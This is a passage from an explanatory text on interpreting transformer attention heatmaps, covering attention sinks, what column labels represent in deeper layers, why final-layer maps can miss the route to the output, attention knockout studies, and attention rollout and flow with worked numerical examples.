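Using Clark and colleagues' data, they found that effective attention matched the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as the texts got longer. Effective attention lacked the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers. This agrees with the norm-based results, which came from a different calculation.

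Norm-based analysis is the more useful of the two methods for most heatmaps. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention changes nothing in a short text. In a sentence of ten tokens, it would usually leave the comma from the first example with its weight of 0.9, although the comma contributes less than the noun. Norm-based analysis measures the length of each contribution, so it shows this difference however long the text is.

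### When to hide the first column

People often hide the first column because it is so bright that nothing else is visible. This is reasonable if the first position contributes little in that head and the reader only wants to see how the head divides the rest of its attention. The first condition is easy to check by comparing the length of f(x) at the first position with its length elsewhere. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several ordinary language models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. Hiding the column is therefore a good default for such models, though individual heads can be exceptions.

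In a decoder, the causal mask is another reason to think that hiding the first column is safe, because it keeps information about later words out of the first position's vector. If the first token is always the same marker, the vector f(x) at that position is the same for every prompt, and even if it is long, it adds only a constant direction. But people often run GPT-2 without a marker, and the first column then belongs to a real word. If a prompt begins with a name that matters to the answer, hiding the column could hide the head's use of that name. BERT and vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can hold content from anywhere in the input.

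Hiding the first token's column is misleading when the question is how active a head is. Fu and colleagues show that if the sink contributes nothing, the head's output equals (1 − sink weight) times the weighted average of the other positions' vectors, with those weights rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one row gives the first token 0.95, another gives it 0.05, and both divide the rest in the same proportions. Hiding the column and rescaling the rows makes them look identical, but the second row moves 19 times as much. For the same reason, readers can't use brightness to compare the activity of two heads when the first column is hidden.

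The simplest solution is to leave the remaining weights as they are, stretch the colour scale if necessary, and print the hidden column's weight beside each row. The token has to stay in the input, because deleting it would change the whole map. The caption should mention the missing column, as Clark and colleagues did when they left [SEP] out of a figure. It could read, "The first column is hidden; it receives between 0.41 and 0.97 of each row's weight. The other weights are not rescaled. In this head, the length of f(x) at the first position is 0.08 times the average."

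## Positions and the words they are labelled with

A heatmap has the same labels in every layer because they come from the input text, but the vectors they label change. In layer 0, the column "cat" stands for the embedding of "cat" plus information about its position. If a layer 0 head gives weight to "The" when it updates "cat", it adds content from "The" to that vector. A layer 1 head that reads from "cat" to update "sat" then also passes on some of the content from "The", even if its own weight on "The" is close to 0.

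Attention maps make this mixing look faster than it is. In BERT base, positions give an average of 97.1% of their attention weight to other positions, but the map leaves out the residual stream, which carries each position's old vector forward. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector that other positions add with the length of the vector that the position keeps. The other positions' share was 18.8% on average and ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

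Small changes at each layer compound. If each of the first eleven layers replaced 18.8% of a vector with content from other words, the original word's share would be 0.812¹¹, or about 10%, by the time the vector reached the final attention layer. This estimate is rough because it ignores the feed-forward networks and any of the original word's content that comes back from other words.

### Two measurements in BERT

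Brunner and colleagues used two methods to measure how much of a token remains at its position. They ran BERT base on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens per pair.

For the first measurement, Brunner and colleagues trained a matrix for each layer to turn the vector at a position back into the embedding that entered the model there. They compared the result with the embeddings of all the tokens in the same input and picked the closest one by angle. On sentences not used in training, this recovered the right token for 93% of the vectors after the last layer. The task was made easier by having only about 58 candidates to choose from, rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The embeddings also include position information, which can help if any of it survives in the vector. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, since an earlier study had found that BERT discards much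 of its position information after layer 3.

The second measurement uses gradients to calculate how strongly the vector at a given position would respond to a small change in each input token's embedding. Dividing each token's result by the total for all tokens gives its share of influence. The table counts layers from 1.

| Vectors after | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
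|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| Layer 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| Layer 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

No attention head takes the vectors after layer 12 as input. The columns of the final layer's heatmap represent the vectors after layer 11. In those vectors too, a token other than the one labelling the position had the largest share at 30% of positions.

If influence were split evenly among 58 tokens, each would have 1.7%, so a token with 10.7% still has about six times an even share. Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby words. The [CLS] position instead draws mainly on the tokens around the first [SEP], where the two sentences meet. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this comes from BERT's training, which also included predicting whether the second sentence followed the first.

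### Why a small share can be enough to recover the token

The two results are compatible because a linear map's output can depend on only a small part of a vector. Suppose the vector at "cat" has three entries. The first is 1 if the token is "cat" and −1 if it is "dog", and the other two are 4 and 5, which come from other words. The position's own token supplies only a tenth of the total, but a map that uses only the first entry identifies that token every time. The gradient measurement counts the influence on all three entries.

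After BERT's last layer, a token other than the position's own has the most influence on the vector at 30% of positions, but the map fails to recover the position's own token at only 7%. So for at least 23% of positions, the map recovers that token even though another one influenced the vector more.

Being able to recover a token from a hidden vector is therefore a weak reason to trust that token as the vector's label. Brunner and colleagues could also recover neighbouring tokens from the same vectors, though much less often. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's hidden vectors preserve its input text exactly, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the text. If every recoverable token counted as a label, many columns would need several labels.

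The meaning of a heatmap cell depends on which part of the vector the head uses, but the heatmap doesn't show this. The head's key and value matrices may respond to the part that identifies "cat", to content from other words, or to a mixture.

### Measurements in decoders

Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) comes closest to measuring what heads read. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, put different tokens at one position in many contexts, and recorded the value vectors there. The token, rather than the context, accounted for 100% of the variation in these vectors in layer 0 and between 61% and 98% in the layers above. In five variants with different feed-forward units, the token's lowest share above layer 0 ranged from 16% to 66%.

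These shares are much higher than the ones for BERT, partly because the two methods add up contributions differently. Suppose a position's own token contributes a vector of length 4, and 48 other tokens each contribute one of length 0.5 in unrelated directions. The token's share of the total length is 4/28, or 14%. Variation is measured with squared lengths, which makes its share 16/28, or 57%. So a token can be by far the largest single influence on a vector, and whether the others together outweigh it can depend on the measure. The models also differ, since BERT can draw context from both sides.

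A decoder also has to turn each position's vector into a prediction of the next token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) identified the vocabulary tokens closest to each position's vector in Gemma-2-2B. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the vectors tended to match the position's own token in early layers and the following token in late ones, with the switch at around layer 17 of 26. In one text containing the words "musical chord into", the token closest to the vector at "chord" was "chord" up to layer 9, "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and "into" from layer 18 onwards. In a late layer's heatmap, the column labelled "chord" may therefore represent a vector that mainly encodes a prediction of "into". The layer at which the switch happened varied between tokens, and the vector at "musical" still matched "musical" in layer 20.

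Many of the closest tokens in the middle layers were meaningless, such as "lenker" and "AddTagHelper". The original token's information may still have been there, encoded differently. Brunner and colleagues saw such a change in BERT. A map trained on the vectors after layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to the vectors after layers 11 and 12, but maps trained on late layers did well. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a separate map for each layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The original token was easiest to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Recovery then improved somewhat before getting worse again near the end, so labels don't become steadily less reliable with each layer.

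*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used linear classifiers to identify each word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, accuracy started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT and least in large decoders. Identifying a base form is harder than picking one token out of a sentence, so the fall in BERT is consistent with Brunner and colleagues' 93%. In the middle layers, the classifiers reached 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream but only about 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention output of the same layer and position. So the label "cat" stays accurate, to the extent it does, mainly because the residual stream carries the word forward.

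Labels for the pieces of a split word become inaccurate especially early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compares words that differ only in their first piece, by copying the vector at the last piece from one run of the model into another. The copy closed 80% of the gap between the runs by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, so the last piece's vector soon holds information about the whole word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b, the last piece becomes harder to recover in the early layers. When "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers", a column labelled "powers" may stand for "empowers" within a few layers.

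A position can also store which token came before it. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, built a transformer with separate weights for storing context and for predicting the next token. Some of its heads record each position's previous token, and others match against that record. A matching head can attend to the column labelled "sat" because "cat" came just before it.

### From "Ivory" to "a"

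*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads, describes a case in which a position's label gave no clue to what a head was responding to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 updates the position of "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", and gives a weight of 0.87 to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". On a heatmap this looks like noise, or perhaps an attention sink.

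Luger and colleagues already had a partial idea of what the head does. They had written 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head seems to link places that don't belong together, but this doesn't account for "a", which is not a place.

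They then broke down the score behind the 0.87 into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that a separately trained network had associated with particular topics. The pair that added most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They looked for a head that connected the two positions and found one in an earlier layer that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes the same Zambia features at "a". The later head's key matrix reads those features, an arrangement called K-composition.

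To test the explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text with other names.

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka (Zambia's capital) | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The word "a" stayed the same throughout, so the word alone can't explain the change in weight. The two Zambian names gave much lower weights than most other countries, as expected if the head tends not to link a place to its own country. But the median of 0.27 is far below 0.87, so being a foreign country accounts for only part of the original weight. The swaps changed only the reading position, so the evidence about what the "a" position holds comes from the features and the earlier head. A more direct test would be to ablate that head and see whether the 0.87 falls.

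The vectors at short function words may often hold information from earlier text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained copies of several OPT, Phi and Llama models to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single position. Reconstruction worked best at determiners (words like "a" and "the") and punctuation marks, and nouns were among the worst positions. A bright column labelled "the" or "," may therefore mark a position that holds a good deal of information from the earlier text, so it is not always an empty sink.

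### The shuffled-embedding test

Abdelhalim and colleagues argue more strongly against reading maps by their labels. They report that after they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the maps "still appeared linguistically structured". If a map looks just as sensible when its labels no longer match the embeddings, then looking sensible is not evidence that the labels are right.

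The published evidence for this is thin. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the test and print none of the altered maps. They describe the models only as transformer-based language models and the data only as short sentences and simple prompts, and they don't explain how they judged whether a map looked structured. A head that always attends to the previous token, for example, would pass such a test because it produces the same diagonal stripe whatever the tokens are, and neighbouring English words are often grammatically related. It would be more convincing to show people real and shuffled maps without telling them which were which, and report how often they could tell the difference.

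They also found that the vectors had moved well away from the original embeddings by the middle layers, but again gave no figures. A vector can move away from its original embedding and still identify the token, as the 93% recovery rate in BERT shows, so their conclusion that deep vectors no longer correspond to individual tokens is too strong.

### What a label safely means

In layer 0, the column labelled "cat" represents the token "cat" at that position. No attention has run yet, so its vector can't contain anything from other positions.

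In a deep layer, the label "cat" reliably identifies only the position where that token entered the model. The vector there usually still identifies "cat", but it also contains information from other tokens, and the head may be using either. In a decoder, that information comes from earlier tokens and may include a prediction of the next one. When [CLS] attends strongly to "cat" in BERT's final layer, the information it receives could have come from any word in the input.

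A reader who wants to make a stronger claim can change the words and run the model again. If replacing "cat" with another word of the same kind barely changes the weight and the head's contribution, the head was probably not using the identity of "cat". If the reader suspects that the content came from another word, such as "chikumbuso", they can test this by replacing that word and leaving the labelled one unchanged.

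## Why the final layer may not show the route to the output

Even a reader who knows what the columns stand for still has to choose a layer, and most people choose the final one. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. A model computes its output from the vector at one position after the final layer. In a GPT this is the last position, and in a BERT classifier it is [CLS].
2. No content can move between positions after the final attention layer, so everything the output depends on must have reached that position by then.
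3. The final layer's map shows which positions that layer reads from.
4. So the map shows what the output depends on.

The first three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The final attention layer is only the last layer where attention can bring in content from other tokens, and that content can arrive in any earlier layer.

### The case for the final layer

In *Visualization and Analysis of Transformer Attention*, Calderaro, Lo Bosco and colleagues (2023) defend inspecting the last layer in vision transformers. They know of methods that follow attention through all layers, such as Abnar and Zuidema's, but consider the last layer's map "very informative" because the model uses that layer's activation to assign the label. They add that the final block has "unquestionably the highest level of abstraction".

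Both reasons are about the vector that comes out of the final layer. That vector determines the label and may well be the most abstract, but the map only concerns what the final layer's attention added to it. Calderaro and colleagues illustrate their maps with everyday photographs, fruit and diseased cassava leaves, but they don't test whether covering the highlighted patches would change the label.

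A vision model called DINO provides better evidence. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained it without any labels. One network learns to match the output of a second network that sees a different crop of the same image, and the second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. Even so, the [CLS] rows of individual heads in DINO's final layer trace the shapes of objects.

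To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the row's weight and compared them with the true outlines of objects in a standard set of photographs. The score is the area the two share as a percentage of the total area they cover. The table gives the best head's score in a small vision transformer.

| Patch size | Random baseline | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
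| 16 × 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

DINO's maps are useful for finding objects. But a match with human outlines is evidence that a map is plausible, and may have little to do with the model's output. Although the final-layer maps of the model trained with labels fit objects hardly better than the random baseline, that model classified 79.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.0% for a simple classifier that used DINO's vectors.

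*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeats the measurement in every layer of several vision transformers. Attention maps from the late layers were much worse at outlining objects in a model trained with labels, and in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, than in models trained on images alone. The differences were smaller in the early and middle layers. Whether the final layer outlines objects depends on how the model was trained, so DINO's maps are a weak reason to trust the final layer of a language model.

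### What earlier layers have already delivered

Suppose a 12-layer model completes "The capital of Italy is". In layer 7, a head that updates "is" gives a weight of 0.8 to "Italy" and adds a vector that raises the score of "Rome" by 5. The residual stream carries this vector to the output. In layer 11, the final layer when counting from 0, the heads put nearly all their weight on the first token and raise the score of "Rome" by only 0.1. The "Italy" column is almost blank on this layer's heatmap, although the answer depends on "Italy".

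If the "Italy" cell in layer 11 were bright instead, it would show that the final layer had read that position too, but not whether the content was new or whether the answer depended on it. The final layer contains only 12 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some of the 12 matter (head 11.10, for instance, can lower the score of a name it attends to), but the final layer's map can't show what the other 132 contributed.

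### Only one row affects the next token

Most of a decoder's final-layer attention map has no effect on the next token; only the last position's row does. In earlier layers, a position's updated vector is passed to the next layer, where later positions can also attend to it. No attention follows the final layer, so each position's updated vector is used only to predict the token after that position.

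When a GPT continues a text, it uses only the prediction at the last position. For a 20-token sentence, each final-layer map has 210 filled cells, and only the 20 in the bottom row can influence the next token. The other 190 belong to predictions of tokens that are already in the text. These cells can't influence later tokens either, because later positions use keys and values that the final layer computes from its input, before its attention runs.

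So a striking pattern in the middle of a final-layer map is irrelevant to the model's answer. The same goes for column totals or averages used to show how much attention a word received, because in a long text nearly all of the total comes from rows that don't affect the answer. In the layer below, any row may matter, because the final layer may read the position that row updates.

Finding the final attention layer can also take some care. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Qwen3.5 mixes ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses less compute and doesn't produce softmax rows. In such a model, layers after the last one with an ordinary map may still move content. Other models add attention layers on top of the main stack, so the main stack's last map isn't the last in the model.

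### Changing the earlier positions

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how long a model goes on needing the vectors at earlier positions. They used four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B and the mathematical model Llemma-7B. The models have 32 layers each. Without any retraining, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interfered from some layer k upwards while the last position went on as usual, and then varied k. They made four kinds of change:

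- *Freezing.* The vectors at all earlier positions stay as they were after layer k. The last position can still read them, but they no longer develop.
- *Randomising.* Random vectors of the same length replace the ones at earlier positions after layer k. In a variant, the entries of each vector are shuffled.
- *Swapping.* The vectors for one word are exchanged for those of another word from a different prompt.
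- *Skipping.* The model leaves out attention altogether in the layers above k.

They tested three of the models on 194 questions about capital cities, 1,000 questions from SQuAD (where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph) and 100 news articles to summarise. They tested Llemma on sums of single-digit numbers, such as "1+2+3=". The table shows how early each change could start without lowering the score.

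| Task | Freezing | Randomising or shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Top half of the layers | Top 30% |
| Sums | Top half | Top 10% |
| SQuAD | From layer 20 (Llama2), 25 (Yi) or 30 (Mistral) | From layers 25–27 (Llama2); Yi and Mistral never fully recovered |
| Summaries | Top 30% (Llama2); Mistral came close | Substantially lower scores in Llama2 and Mistral |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models, "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France". The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third. By then, the information from "Italy" that determined the answer had already reached the last position. A heatmap of those top layers could therefore show strong attention to "Italy" or none at all, and the answer would be the same.

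Freezing is weaker evidence because the last position can still attend to the frozen vectors. If a model still performs well with vectors frozen from layer k, that shows only that they were ready by then. On the sums, Llemma still performed well with freezing from layer 16, but skipping attention reduced it to chance level whichever layer the skipping started from. It seems that the numbers' vectors were ready halfway through the layers, and that the last position kept attending to them almost until the final layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that this happens because every token in a sum matters. On the other tasks, skipping had much the same effect as shuffling.

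Mistral's results on SQuAD are another exception. It matched its normal score only when freezing began at layer 30 of 32, so changes to the paragraph's vectors still mattered near the top of the model. The upper layers can't be dismissed for a task like this, though this result doesn't single out the final one.

Skipping attention can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to moving information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model that predicts the symbol ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant parts of layer 3's attention output lowered this only to 0.498. Removing the last part destroyed the prediction, probably because that part keeps the vectors at their usual size. In layer 2, removing the other parts cut the probability to below 0.001 even though a similar part remained. If skipping a whole layer breaks the model, the cause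 may be the loss of a constant part like this one, so the failure on sums is harder to interpret than the swap.

A newer model, Llama-3-8B, also handles arithmetic differently. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave it prompts such as "Calculate: 215+308 = " and removed the attention output from a chosen layer and every layer above it, counting the 32 layers from 1. On problems that the model normally solved, accuracy was about 0% when layers 17 to 32 lost their attention output, but at least 99.9% when layer 17 kept its output and only the 15 layers above it lost theirs.

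Yan also copied vectors from one prompt to another. From layer 17 on, copying only the vector at the last position always made the model give the other prompt's answer. In the lower layers, copying that vector never had this effect, but copying the vectors at all the other positions nearly always did. So the final layer's heatmap could be blank for these sums and the model would still answer correctly.

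Neither experiment shows why the two results differ. In Yan's prompts, numbers up to 1,000 are single tokens, so the model has few positions to read. Yan also tested only problems that the model got right, while Llemma solved about 80% of the two-number sums and half of the three-number ones. But every number matters in Yan's sums too, so that alone can't make a model need attention through the final layer.

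### Blocking attention layer by layer

Attention knockout is a more targeted test. It stops one position from attending to certain others in certain layers, just as the causal mask hides later positions, and the remaining weights increase so that the row still sums to 1. In the invented row for "sat", blocking "cat" changes the weights from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.27, 0 and 0.73.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied this to factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), and measured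 how much the answer's probability fell.

Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words reduced it by 35–45%, with the critical layers coming earlier. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does. A map from any one layer is likely to miss one of these steps.

Other measurements suggest that, in between, the early feed-forward networks add related facts to the vector at the subject's last token. The vector for "Iron Man", for example, comes close to tokens such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". An attention layer then appears to extract the fact needed to complete the prompt. In 68% of the prompts to GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. In those layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's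 own vector, so the heads were doing more than copying. Geva and colleagues traced some of these extractions to particular heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J), because content blocked in one layer may already have passed to the last position in the layer before. The result is therefore less precise about individual layers. Blocking the last position from attending directly to a word also doesn't stop that word's content from reaching it through other words.

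*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how much these detours can matter. A vision-language model reads a letter from an image and gives it as the answer after a colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the image in every head left the answer unchanged in 98.5% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens just before the colon, and the colon could get it by attending to them. Blocking only those tokens from the image left 96.4% of answers unchanged. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% unchanged, even though the colon's attention to the image was blocked in just 32 heads. With only the colon blocked in every head, its row in the heatmap would show zero attention to the image in every layer, even though the answer came from the image.

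Newer language models also do much of this reading well before the final layer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the subject contributes long vectors to the last position, both for correct answers and for one of the study's two kinds of false answer. Because the study measures the length of these contributions, sinks with short vectors don't inflate the result. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeats the knockout approach on several families of models. In Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward networks to recalling a fact at the subject's last token, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found in older models. Some of the relevant reading therefore happens in early layers at the subject's last token, and the heatmap row for the last position doesn't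 show it.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, tested Laya, an encoder that chooses between options, in more detail. Each option has a marker followed by a name and a description, and Laya computes one score per marker. They moved every name onto another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description. Their fine-tuned version followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

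Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 0 to 27) cut this to 16.2%. Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the block hadn't broken the model in general. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the names would be read in the first third of the layers, so they would also have inspected the wrong maps, though not the final ones. The amount of attention correlated with the effect of blocking across layers (rank correlation 0.73), but not across heads (0.01). Laya also has two more transformer layers after layer 27, so the last map of its encoder isn't the model's final attention map.

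### Which layers attend to the right text

Two studies from 2026 instead compare layers by whether attention lands on the passage that contains the needed information. Both use questions that take several steps to answer.

In *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which turns text into vectors for search. One of their questions asks for the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont. A first document describes her as the "eldest daughter of George II", a clue that should lead to the document about the right George II, a prince of Waldeck. For each layer, Song and colleagues selected the eight heads whose attention from the question fell most heavily on such clues, extracted the text those heads attended to, and used it to search for the next document.

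The pattern was similar on three sets of questions. The share of correct documents found fell over layers 0 to 3, stayed low up to layer 12 and rose unevenly to a peak at layer 23. It then fluctuated until layer 34 and dropped clearly in layer 35, the last one. The final layer gave a worse result than many of the layers just below it.

Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, split questions into sub-questions and checked how highly each layer's attention ranked the paragraph that answered each one. They tested Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. Only some layers ranked the right paragraphs highly, and most of these were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers worked best for sub-questions that could be answered on their own, and later layers worked best for those that depended on a previous answer.

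To answer a question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire, a model first needs the year, 1871, and then the population in that year. According to Fu, Do and colleagues, background such as the year is unlikely to get much attention in the layers that retrieve best, because earlier layers have already built it into the vectors. A heatmap from a late layer might therefore highlight the population figure and leave the sentence about the fire almost blank, although the answer needs both.

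Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the last layer of Qwen-2 was good at finding relevant text, but Fu, Do and colleagues consider those experiments very limited. The final layer may be a good choice for some models and tasks, but that has to be checked each time.

All these scores measure plausibility, because they compare attention with passages that people or a matching rule marked as relevant. Song and colleagues write that their results don't explain causally how the model reasons. Both studies also combine the rows of all the question's tokens, so their scores for the last layer include rows that can't affect the next token.

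Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, found a similar drop on a task with a clear right answer. They fine-tuned BERT to solve nested problems such as "the first of 2, 3, the largest of 1, 5, 6…". In layer 10 (counting from 1), the brightest columns were often those of the answers to the inner problems and to the whole problem. In the final layer, 12, the right answer was still bright, but so were irrelevant numbers. When they trained only one layer, accuracy on an easier version of the task was 86.1% with layer 10 and 80.8% with layer 12.

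The training result is weak evidence about the maps, since a change to layer 10 also changes the input to the two layers above it. Ballout and colleagues also hid BERT's markers to make the maps clearer. This appears to remove the [CLS] row, the only final-layer row that a standard BERT classifier uses. Some of the noise they saw in layer 12 may therefore have been in rows that couldn't affect the answer.

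### Early gathering and late retrieval

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe models that gather information first and process it afterwards, while the retrieval studies find the best attention in the second half of the layers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same relative depth counts as early in one study and late in the other. Layer 23 of 36 is about two thirds of the way up, and the swap from "Italy" to "France" stopped working at about the same relative depth.

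The tasks also differ. To name the capital of Italy, a model has to take one fact from one word. In a question with several steps, the second step depends on the result of the first, so the model has to do some of its reading in later layers. Mistral's sensitivity on SQuAD up to layer 30 is consistent with this, as that task also involves finding a phrase in a long text.

The final layer is a poor choice for both short factual prompts and questions with several steps. On a short factual prompt, attention has usually moved the needed content into place many layers earlier, so the final map may show only sinks or repeated reading of the same content that has no effect on the output. On a question with several steps, the final map may show part of the last step, but the results of the earlier steps are already in the vectors, so they no longer appear as attention to their source.

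To test whether a bright cell in the bottom row of the final layer matters, a reader can block that cell and run the model again. If the answer changes, the final layer's attention to that position mattered. If it doesn't, information from that word may still have reached the output through an earlier layer, so the reader can then block the same position across a range of lower layers, including the routes that pass through other tokens.

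## Combining the maps of all layers

Testing routes by blocking attention takes a new run of the model for each suspected route, but the attention maps from all layers can be combined by arithmetic after a single run. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to combine them, attention rollout and attention flow. Both estimate how much information from each input token reaches a given position by a given layer.

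A single map can't give that estimate, even when it describes its own head accurately. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) compared BERT's attention weights with gradient measurements of what each head's output depends on. For the vectors that a head reads directly, the correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When the gradients were traced back to the input tokens, the two patterns no longer matched. In later layers, most heads attended mainly to words after the current position, but the content they collected came about equally from words before and after it, because the vectors they read already held content from earlier words.

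### Rollout and flow, step by step

Attention rollout has three steps:

1. Average the maps of all the heads in a layer, which gives one map A per layer.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so this assumes that each position keeps half of its old content and takes the other half through attention.
3. Multiply the adjusted maps of successive layers. Each entry of the product adds up all the routes from an input token to a position, and each route counts as the product of its steps.

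Attention flow starts with the same two steps. It then treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from an input token to the position. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that use the same pipe share its capacity.

For example, after the phrase "the key to the cabinets", a model has to predict either a singular verb, to match "key", or a plural one, as "cabinets" might suggest. These invented weights cover two layers and three positions, and "verb" is the position where the model makes the prediction.

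| Position being updated | key | cabinets | verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: key | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1: cabinets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layer 1: verb | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2: verb | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In the last map, "key" and "cabinets" each have a weight of 0.10. But the verb position has a weight of 0.80, and it had already attended mostly to "key" in layer 1.

After the second step, the layer 1 rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.40, 0.05, 0.55), and the verb's row in layer 2 is (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The next table lists the routes from each noun to the verb position.

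| Route | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| "key", through its own position | 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.050 | 0.05 |
| "key", through "cabinets" | 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.013 | 0.05 |
| "key", through the verb position | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.360 | 0.40 |
| Total for "key" | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| "cabinets", through its own position | 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.038 | 0.05 |
| "cabinets", through the verb position | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.05 |
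| Total for "cabinets" | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both methods give "key" a value about five times as high as "cabinets". The rest of the rollout, about 0.50, belongs to the verb position's own token, so the three values sum to 1. The flow value for that token is 0.55, for a total of 1.15, so flow values can't be read as shares. In this example, flow can be computed by adding up the routes from each noun, because no two of them use the same connection. With more layers they do, and flow then requires a maximum-flow algorithm. This makes flow slow on long texts, because a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation for rollout and 10,000 times as much for flow.

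Flow has one theoretical advantage over raw attention weights, which is that attention flows are Shapley values and raw weights can't be. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) cite a proof of this by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. But dividing the payoff fairly doesn't guarantee that a game built from attention weights resembles the model. Eggen and colleagues note that their own attention-based Shapley values are only as faithful as the simplified game behind them.

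### The verb-agreement study

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on the same kind of task. They trained a small transformer to read a sentence cut off before a verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The model has 6 layers with 8 heads each and no causal mask, and a classifier makes the prediction from the final vector at [CLS]. The predictions were right 96% of the time.

To measure a word's importance, they replaced it with a marker for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] row in each layer. The table gives averages over 2,000 sentences, with layers counted from 1.

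| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
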